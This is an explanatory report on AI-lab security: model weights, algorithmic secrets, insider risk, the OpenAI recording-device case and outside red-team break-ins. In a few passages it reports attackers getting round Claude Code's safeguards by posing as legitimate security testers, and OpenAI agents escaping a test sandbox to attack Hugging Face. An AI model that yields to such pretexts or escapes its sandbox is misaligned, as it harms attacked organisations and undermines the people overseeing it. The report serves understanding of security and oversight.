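# How staff at AI labs judge their leaders on security, insider risk and theft by foreign states

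## What AI labs have to protect and what it means for staff to trust their leaders

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their employees see some of how their leaders protect the models and the research behind them, and some think poorly of it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Reuters reported in early November, in a story carried by NDTV, that a number of former employees were not surprised. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

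Taken alone, the reaction is weak evidence about OpenAI's security. It is easy to be unsurprised after the fact, and the five sources are anonymous. OpenAI's security staff also found the device just two days after it was planted, according to the Justice Department's account in Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions show the security programme "doing its job". But the reaction is evidence about trust, because these people had apparently stopped expecting their former leaders to keep spies out. Whether that was fair depends on what a lab has to guard and against whom.

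### What a thief could take

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to them because they hold the results of all the expensive work of building a model in one file. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the model's architecture (its structure before training, which he might infer from the weights) and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running the model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

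Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets. The file runs to terabytes, so a lab has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy it. Few people who work with a model need to read the whole file, so a lab can keep it on central servers and let staff reach it only through software that resists copying. Customers never hold the file. OpenAI said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it gives third parties access to its most capable models through an API, a channel for sending requests to a model, to keep control of the weights and source code.

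No such arrangement is possible for algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building and training models. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among them model designs, training techniques, ways of improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it more cheaply. According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

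A valuable method can be compact enough to leak in conversation. Participants in the RAND workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, which could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Methods are also spread across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their defence around compartmentalisation, which gives each employee access only to the information they need for their own work. This disrupts daily work more than locking up a file does, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects.

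Labs also have to protect their plans and conversations. According to Information Age, the Justice Department said that meetings in the bugged room regularly dealt with proprietary research, product plans and business development. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Both statements can be true, because controls on files don't stop a microphone. Stopping one takes physical measures such as sweeps for devices, limits on who may enter a room, and soundproofing.

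### Insider risk

AI labs face threats from insiders as well as outsiders. Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages a lab's work.

A deliberate insider acts by choice, for money, out of a grievance or on behalf of a foreign government that placed him in the job. The former Google employee whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets for China was a deliberate insider. A coerced insider acts because someone is threatening him or his family. RAND lists extortion alongside bribery as a way to get access to model weights. A careless insider means no harm, but talks too freely at a conference or leaves a sensitive document open on a train.

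Vetting and monitoring may catch an employee who steals deliberately, but they do much less for one under threat, who needs protection and a reason to believe that reporting the threat will not end his career. Preventing careless leaks mostly requires training staff and limiting what each person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts, whose top concern was human intelligence, meaning spying through people. Their report also lists employees who accidentally reveal information among the major risks that technical controls alone cannot address.

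### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks a lab's defences by the strongest attacker they would probably withstand. The scale runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attack, with a rough estimate of the people, time and money involved.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
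| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money and skill but starts with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
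| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for insider risk. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a technical standard for that level, came out in 2026. The experts RAND interviewed agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply on the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

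Public knowledge of the labs' security comes largely from outsiders' estimates. Lisa Thiergart, in an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI as *Security*, judged that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that no public statement confirmed this. She also said that researchers' own machines, including laptops, sometimes still held model weights, which would fail RAND's SL2 benchmark because it confines weights to servers. An undated essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the companies slightly higher, at broadly SL3. The two estimates are close, but they differ on whether a lab could stop a thief among its own staff. On either estimate, a determined state would probably get in.

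It would be unfair to blame a lab's leaders for all of that. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as their top priority. The paper argues that labs face state threats that no single company can handle. Several of its authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services and could profit from its advice, though a call for government deterrence doesn't obviously help sell audits. Staff can reasonably blame leaders for failing to reach SL3, but it is less fair to blame them for failing to reach SL5 if no company can do that alone.

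### What it means to trust a leader with security

Trust here means accepting vulnerability to someone else's decisions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. The definition comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. It fits AI labs well. An engineer cannot inspect most of the company's defences, but if they fail, years of her work may end up with a rival government and she may become a target herself.

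Ability is one of three grounds on which people decide to trust, according to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. It means competence in the matter at hand and does not carry over from one field to another, so an excellent research director may know little about counter-espionage. OpenAI's ability in security was tested in July 2026, when three researchers from the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some internal systems, as Hacktron told Reuters. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

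Benevolence is a leader's goodwill towards the people who trust them, apart from the leader's own profit. In security, leaders show it by how they treat employees whom a foreign intelligence service might threaten. RAND includes proactive protection of people who handle sensitive material in SL5. A lab that offered this protection before reaching SL5 would be looking after its staff as well as its sensitive material.

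Leaders have integrity if they keep to principles that their staff accept, including telling the truth and keeping promises. Staff can judge this partly by whether leaders follow their lab's published safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and lists security for model weights as a common element. A leader who signs such a policy and then quietly breaks it to meet a deadline has an integrity problem, even if the security team is good.

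A breach can damage trust in two ways. In a competence failure, the leader tried to protect something and could not. In an integrity failure, the leader chose not to protect it or was untruthful about it. The breach may look the same from outside in both cases, and the difference lies in what the leader knew beforehand and said afterwards. If nobody had noticed a hole in an internal tool, the breach is a competence failure. If an engineer had reported the hole and the leader left it open to meet a launch date while assuring staff that security came first, it is an integrity failure, which better engineers would not fix.

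Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest national adversaries. He put this down to competition and did not accuse anyone of lying. If he is right, the problem lies in the leaders' priorities, and new security tools will help only as long as they do not slow the company down. OpenAI's recent steps mostly address doubts about competence. It told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and on 2 November it announced another "internal security sprint", in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use its models to test its defences. Doubts about priorities are harder to settle, and the useful evidence will come from how leaders act when a security measure threatens to delay a release.

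Leaders have to trust their staff too. Every researcher who learns a training method could take it to a competitor, but no lab can make progress without telling researchers its methods. NDTV reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract employees and partly because open discussion produces ideas. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Stricter compartmentalisation also lets each employee see less of the lab's defences, so she has to rely more on what her leaders say about them.

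### Who decides

Several people share responsibility for security at a lab. The chief information security officer runs the defences, monitoring and incident response. The chief executive sets priorities for the whole company and can overrule the security chief. A president, if the lab has one, may hold as much practical authority as the chief executive delegates. The board oversees them all, and staff who think executives are ignoring them may turn to it, as some at OpenAI did. It is hard to tell from formal titles who will prevail when security conflicts with a release schedule. RAND treats the security team's authority as part of security itself, and its SL4 benchmark requires that the team be able to refuse compromises that other parts of the organisation want.

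OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The employees spoke anonymously in the article, which DT Next carried in late September 2026, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes security concerns seriously and recognises "a need to move faster", but his quoted reply did not address who makes security decisions. Brockman's role extends well beyond research. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*, he told the chief revenue officer in August that her time at the company was ending.

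If the employees' account is accurate, it affects which leaders staff should hold responsible for which decisions. Stuckey joined only in October 2024, so complaints about security in 2023 cannot be about him. Altman's distance from daily decisions does not absolve him, because a chief executive who delegates security still decides how much the company spends on it. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that in August he had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. With that much control over engineers, Sottiaux can get defences built quickly, but he is also responsible for the products those engineers would otherwise be building.

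## How likely staff think spying and theft by states are

The more likely it is that somebody is spying on OpenAI, the stronger the case for moving engineers off its products to build defences. Some people who have worked at the labs think spying is close to certain. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said in October 2026 that he was "90% certain" rival spies were inside the major labs. Researchers don't normally see counter-intelligence files, so unless he can point to a case, his figure is best read as a judgement about spies' motive and opportunity.

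That kind of judgement is reasonable, since bribing or threatening one engineer would cost far less than the $1 billion that RAND allows for a state's top-priority operation. But a state may want an agent inside a lab and be able to afford one without having managed to place one, so the argument doesn't show how often states succeed.

Staff also feared theft by states before the present race between the labs. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, describes employees in the early years who feared that a state would steal their work, and Altman invoking America's adversaries when he spoke to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, warned of foreign theft in an internal memo. Altman's warnings are poor evidence of how large the threat was, because a chief executive can have other reasons to invoke a foreign rival. The possibility that a hostile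 government might build the technology first is a reason to work faster as well as to protect the research. Employees who accepted it as a reason to work faster could fairly expect Altman to take protecting the research just as seriously.

### What a 90% belief implies about a colleague

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and each has the same small chance *p* of being a foreign agent, independently of the others. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that nobody is an agent is (1 − *p*)^5000, so a 90% chance of at least one agent requires:

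1 − (1 − *p*)^5000 = 0.9

*p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/5000) ≈ 0.00046

That is about 1 in 2,170 per person, or 2.3 agents on average in the whole company. Coxon's view therefore gives an employee almost no reason to suspect any particular colleague, since one picked at random would still be more than 99.95% likely to be innocent.

The result for the company changes a great deal with small differences in the chance per person, and with the number of staff.

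| Chance that one employee is an agent | At least one among 500 staff | At least one among 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 2,170 | 21% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1% | 10% |

Nobody can tell from working with colleagues whether one in 2,000 of them is a spy or one in 10,000. In a lab of 5,000 people, the first rate makes at least one spy very likely, and the second makes it less likely than not. So it would be a mistake to treat "90%" as a measurement.

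The per-person odds also depend on what "inside the major labs" means. With three labs of 5,000 people each, a 90% chance of at least one spy among them requires odds of only about 1 in 6,500 per person, while a 90% chance that all three have a spy requires about 1 in 1,500. These figures assume that each person's chance of being a spy is independent, which is doubtful because a state that gets one agent into a lab may use that agent to bring in others. If agents always came in groups of five, a 90% chance of a spy in a single lab of 5,000 would require about 1 in 435 per person. That is five times higher than if they came singly, but still a very weak reason to distrust any one colleague.

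Even a test that detected 90% of agents and wrongly flagged only 1% of everybody else would pick out about two agents and 50 innocent employees. This is a problem for any proposal to vet foreign nationals as a group.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty, and most public information about the case comes from prosecutors.

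According to an FBI press release carried in The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*, OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September in a USB port on the back of a television in the executive conference room, where leaders also discussed dealings with governments. Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a memory card and a detachable camera sensor. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* reports that the model sells for $14. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said that it had advanced encryption and was designed to evade detection. The device may be both cheap and sophisticated, since most of the work would have gone into the software.

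Prosecutors cite questions that Alfozan allegedly put to two AI systems as evidence of preparation. The first was a productivity tool he used at work. He allegedly asked it about building addresses, the size and calendars of meeting rooms, and where senior leaders were. The questions ran from 17 August to 16 September and included a request for the day's meetings in a particular room, according to the account of the complaint in *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat.

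The second system was a chatbot, which prosecutors have not named. Between 24 and 30 September, an account associated with Alfozan's wife, which shared several identifiers with his own, submitted prompts about how to build, install, hide and remotely access an audio recorder. On 27 and 28 September, prompts from the same account mentioned the custom header and the MAC address of the device that OpenAI later found. A MAC address identifies a piece of hardware on a network, so these prompts tie the account to that particular recorder. OpenAI thinks the device was installed on about 28 September.

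The room had no camera, so there is no footage of the installation. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near the room during September. Kikar HaShabbat reports that the complaint lists eight occasions, while The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports nearly a dozen.

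After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera allegedly filmed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television. Around the same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and work out who had planted it. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser, doubted this in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*. He thought people had done the key investigative work, the models had at most helped, and the company had an interest in using the incident as marketing. Pilton was commenting from outside the investigation, but the evidence in the complaint is ordinary (chat records, camera footage, a bag with a wallet in it), and this case gives staff little reason to think AI will reliably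 find the next spy.

#### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors described Alfozan's connection to Saudi Arabia mainly in filings meant to keep him in jail. He was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative there, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. "Saudi needs you more then the US", the royal wrote on WhatsApp, and Alfozan answered "100", a common way of agreeing. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for.

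Investigators also reported a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs", and questions that Alfozan had put to an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. These two details deserve some caution because they are second-hand, from UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, a summary of reporting by Fortune. According to the same summary, the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered in writing to cover his bail and to refuse him travel documents if the court released him. A government might do that for a valued agent or for a citizen in trouble abroad.

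Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, said that the flight had been booked in advance, that Alfozan had a naturalisation interview on 6 November, and that people should not draw conclusions from his nationality. In a later filing, the defence denied that he had any "special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and said that he had given investigators access to his phone.

Some of the contacts also fit a career he had described openly. The Los Angeles Times found that in a podcast recorded in Arabic, he talked about building expertise in the United States and eventually going home. He said this advice came from Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who visited the Bay Area in 2016. He was also listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh. These facts make messages from influential Saudis less surprising, though they don't explain a recorder behind a television.

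#### The charge and the later evidence

The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The indictment does not charge him with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). To prove the recording offence, prosecutors don't have to show who was meant to hear the recordings. In October they told the court that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that his conduct was criminal whatever his motive.

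OpenAI had recovered no files from the memory card in the device. But on 23 November prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of these dealt with possible trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had sorted the files by date and renamed them by content. Some had AI-generated transcripts, and he appeared to have uploaded at least a few files to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what looked like a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

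Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan the next day on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse remarked that the case did not, for the moment, involve a "spy story", as The Times of Israel reported in *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The week before, prosecutors had conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for another government. But at the hearing, one of them said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. His current lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

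Prosecutors have strong evidence that an employee secretly recorded his company's meetings, but their evidence that Saudi Arabia was involved is suggestive and incomplete. The case therefore doesn't prove that states have agents in the labs. Officials have at times spoken as if Saudi involvement were settled. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used the arrest to argue for winning a "global super intelligence race".

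For OpenAI's staff, the November filing may matter more than the question of Saudi involvement. If the prosecutors are right about the dates, someone had been recording conversations at OpenAI for weeks before the recorder was found, so finding it after two days no longer looks so quick. How much this reflects on the security team depends on how he did it, because it is much harder to stop someone from using a phone to record a meeting he belongs in than to stop him from bugging a room he has no right to enter. The company's assurance about weights, source code and customer data did not cover those conversations.

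### The Google case and other insiders

The case of Linwei Ding at Google has progressed further. He joined in 2019 and worked on software for the company's supercomputing data centres. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, which drew on the indictment of March 2024, he began taking confidential files about three years later and uploaded more than 500 over roughly a year. He copied material into the Notes application on his Apple computer, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to his own Google Cloud account, so the transfers would not stand out. At the time, he was secretly working for two AI start-ups in China, one of which he had founded. One of his documents included a promise to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

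Google noticed some of the uploads in December 2023. Ding told an internal investigator that he was only keeping evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. That week, prosecutors said, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the building three times to make it look as if he was there. Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google learned only afterwards that he had pitched his company at an investor conference in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

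Ding's case supports the fear that an insider can take valuable AI technology for a long time before anyone stops him, even at a company with Google's resources. It is weaker evidence that foreign governments plant agents in the labs. He had been at Google for years before he started copying files, and he was building his own business. Economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but that government need not have recruited him or even known who he was. A lab looking for employees with handlers abroad could easily miss one who acts alone to profit from its secrets.

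A grand jury has also indicted three Silicon Valley engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The Justice Department alleges in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* that they transferred confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran.

The clearest case of a state recruiting staff at an American technology company happened at Twitter and did not involve AI. In the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, prosecutors accused the men of getting information about Twitter users and passing it to Saudi officials, who wanted to identify critics of the government. One of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, was found guilty of acting as an agent of a foreign government, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.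 Prosecutors have not brought that kind of charge against Alfozan. The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors could charge him, and they cited his departure when they argued for keeping Alfozan in jail.

None of these cases involves the theft of a frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. On OpenAI's account, the Alfozan case does not change that. But a lab can have spies without catching any. Suppose the security team at the invented lab with 2.3 agents on average has a one-in-ten chance of catching each agent. The chance that it has never caught anyone is then 0.1^0.1, or about 79%. A lab with no spies would have the same clean record, so the record is only weak evidence about whether Coxon is right. It would be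 stronger evidence at a lab whose security would probably catch a spy.

### Attacks and copying that need no spy

States can also misuse a lab's technology without stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its coding agent Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The group broke into a few of them, and Claude did most of the work. The attackers didn't need the model's weights or an insider at Anthropic, because they used customer accounts and got round the model's safeguards by pretending to run legitimate security tests.

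The relevant defences against this attack were the model's refusals and account monitoring. Better vetting of employees would not have helped. It is fair to judge Anthropic's leaders on how soon they noticed the attack, but this is hard for outsiders to do because the account of it comes from Anthropic itself.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A company with enough ordinary accounts can do this. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly accused Chinese labs of distillation. Both companies compete with the labs they accuse. Even where the accusations are true, the copier gets neither the weights nor the unpublished training methods, and a Chinese company is not automatically acting for its government. An employee who counts every report of Chinese copying as a sign of spies among the staff will overestimate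 insider risk.

### Leaders' own dealings with foreign governments

A lab's leaders may be doing business with the governments their security staff guard against. Humain, whose meetings Alfozan allegedly asked about, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The Straits Times reported that the merged business, now called SpaceXAI, is working with Humain on a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. These are open commercial deals, and nobody has shown that they led to a leak. But they put staff in an odd position, because contact with Saudi officials can be a warning sign in an engineer even when it is part of the chief executive's job.

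In a message to employees that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. Staff could disagree with the decision, but they heard the case against it from Amodei himself. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, that helps people see a leader as having integrity, even if they dislike the policy.

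Staff have more reason to worry about foreign access to a lab's technology than about foreign investment. An investor with no rights to technical information learns little that would help it copy a model. But if a lab runs its best models in a data centre abroad, the host government can physically reach the machines that hold the weights. To judge whether such a deal is safe, employees need to know which models will run there, who will be able to enter the building, and whether the security team could have refused the deal.

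## What employees can see of their lab's security

Few employees will ever read the terms of a data-centre deal, so they judge their lab's security by what they see at work: which files they can open, whether anyone checks the tools they use, how long a reported flaw goes unfixed, and whether outsiders get in.

Access is the easiest of these for employees to test. An engineer who can open the code for a project she has nothing to do with knows that her company hasn't compartmentalised it, but she doesn't know whether opening the file set off an alert. NDTV reported that Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors can cite his questions, so OpenAI evidently had a record of them. His colleagues could easily have noticed how much they could find with the tool, but it would have been much harder for them to tell what the company recorded.

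The time a lab takes to fix a security flaw is better evidence about its leaders than the flaw itself, since every large company has flaws. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), whose authors run Gladstone AI, a company that studies the risks of AI to national security, cites a former OpenAI researcher who said he knew of several serious flaws. He said one could give users access to the weights of the lab's most valuable model. Another, which testers had described in internal documents and on Slack, would have let any employee copy weights out of the company unnoticed. By his account, security staff and managers knew about both flaws, and both went unfixed for months.

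In 2025 the anonymous witness still did not know whether anyone had fixed the flaws. His is a single account, and the published report leaves out the technical detail others would need to check it. But his uncertainty is probably typical, because an employee may notice a flaw and never learn whether it was fixed.

Outsiders who report flaws to OpenAI have had mixed experiences. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, described one case in a New York Times article carried by DT Next. He said that a bug his team reported in September 2026 languished in OpenAI's official reward programme until he wrote to friends at the company and to Stuckey, who were all responsive. The bug would have exposed a ChatGPT user's entire chat history to an attacker who had already compromised the user's device. OpenAI fixed it and paid the group $500. The company told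 the Times that it took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. In July, Hacktron reported a problem that OpenAI fixed within 14 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. An employee's opinion of the company would depend heavily on which of these cases they had heard about.

### Code, research notes and internal tools

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some employees had long worried about how widely information was available inside the company. OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single store open to many of its engineers. The five said that anyone with access to the code could see the details behind many of the company's projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

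Companies benefit from keeping their code in a single store because engineers can reuse each other's work and fix a shared component once for everybody. However, a thief with one stolen account, or one dishonest employee, can then reach a great deal at once.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. But people familiar with the company's architecture told The Wall Street Journal that the monorepo was a large repository of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, though they did not think it held the weights (*Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, republished by Mint).

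OpenAI and the Journal's sources agree about the weights but disagree about the methods. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for both accounts, since it refers to "much" of the most sensitive work rather than all of it. But an assurance about weights does little to reassure an employee who is worried about stolen methods.

Reuters also noted that the monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred attackers. A thief had to work out which files mattered, and the names and comments in code often mean little to anyone outside the team that wrote them. The longer he spent reading, the more chances the security team had to notice him. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps on their own, remove most of that delay. An agent can read a file, follow its references to other files, and work out what each part does until it finds what its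 user wanted. Several agents can search different parts of the monorepo at once.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a store holds 100,000 files and a skilled engineer can read and understand 100 a day. Reading them all would take 1,000 working days, or about four years. Ten AI agents that each needed ten seconds per file would finish in about 28 hours. Disorganized files therefore protect a company much less than they used to, and limits on access matter more. Watching for unusual reading may also help less, because engineers now use agents to search the same code in their ordinary work, so a burst of automated reading no longer stands out.

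OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code, according to the five people. Some employees feared that a motivated spy could still find crucial information there. Such notes can help a thief more than code does, because researchers use them to explain what they tried and why it worked. OpenAI said that it has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed. Some complaints may therefore be out of date, especially those from people who left before the change.

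Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, even the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own work and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. An untested change could leave a way in for outsiders, and a hole in a sandbox can also let a model out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though Reuters did not trace that escape to an unreviewed change.

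OpenAI replied that it has a strong approach to security under Stuckey and now reviews its internal tools regularly. This doesn't contradict the complaint, which was about past practice. Any engineer who modifies one of the tools can check the claim about reviews by seeing whether someone reviews her change.

### Two break-ins by outside researchers

Two small security firms got into leading labs in 2026. An outsider who gets in proves that a lab has a vulnerability, but a failed attempt proves much less because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

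Three Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI in July in less than three days, spending under $3,000 on AI usage, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). From employees' ChatGPT accounts, they could read files in the monorepo and suggest changes to them. As proof, they proposed adding their firm's name to a documentation file, a change OpenAI did not accept. They said they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. Mint reported that OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes.

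In a shared Slack channel, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to messages that The New York Times saw. "We just felt like they were angry at us," said Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The sum seems small for access to the company's code because, according to InfoCity, it covered only the flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system, and the other flaw fell outside the reward programme. Stuckey's irritation is understandable, since the researchers had entered real employees' accounts, but it could make an employee hesitate before bringing him bad news.

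Hacktron's researchers spent fewer than nine working days between them on the break-in and, leaving aside their own pay, less than a third of the $10,000 that RAND allows an attacker at SL2. This does not show that OpenAI falls short of SL2, because RAND's levels describe how well a lab protects its weights, and nobody has suggested that Hacktron reached OpenAI's weights. RAND also set its figures in 2024, when AI models could do much less of an attacker's work.

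According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, AI agents run by Cathedral Systems broke into Anthropic within 12 hours, after the company's human researchers had tried for a few days without success. Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models. Cathedral has since agreed to test OpenAI's defences.

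Anthropic confirmed in October that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It then kept the affected services off until their suppliers confirmed they had closed the gaps, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the reward programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

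Both companies have money at stake. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government and to businesses, so an alarming report is its best advertisement, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at The Washington Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better, but said connections to outside software are a huge problem for any company.

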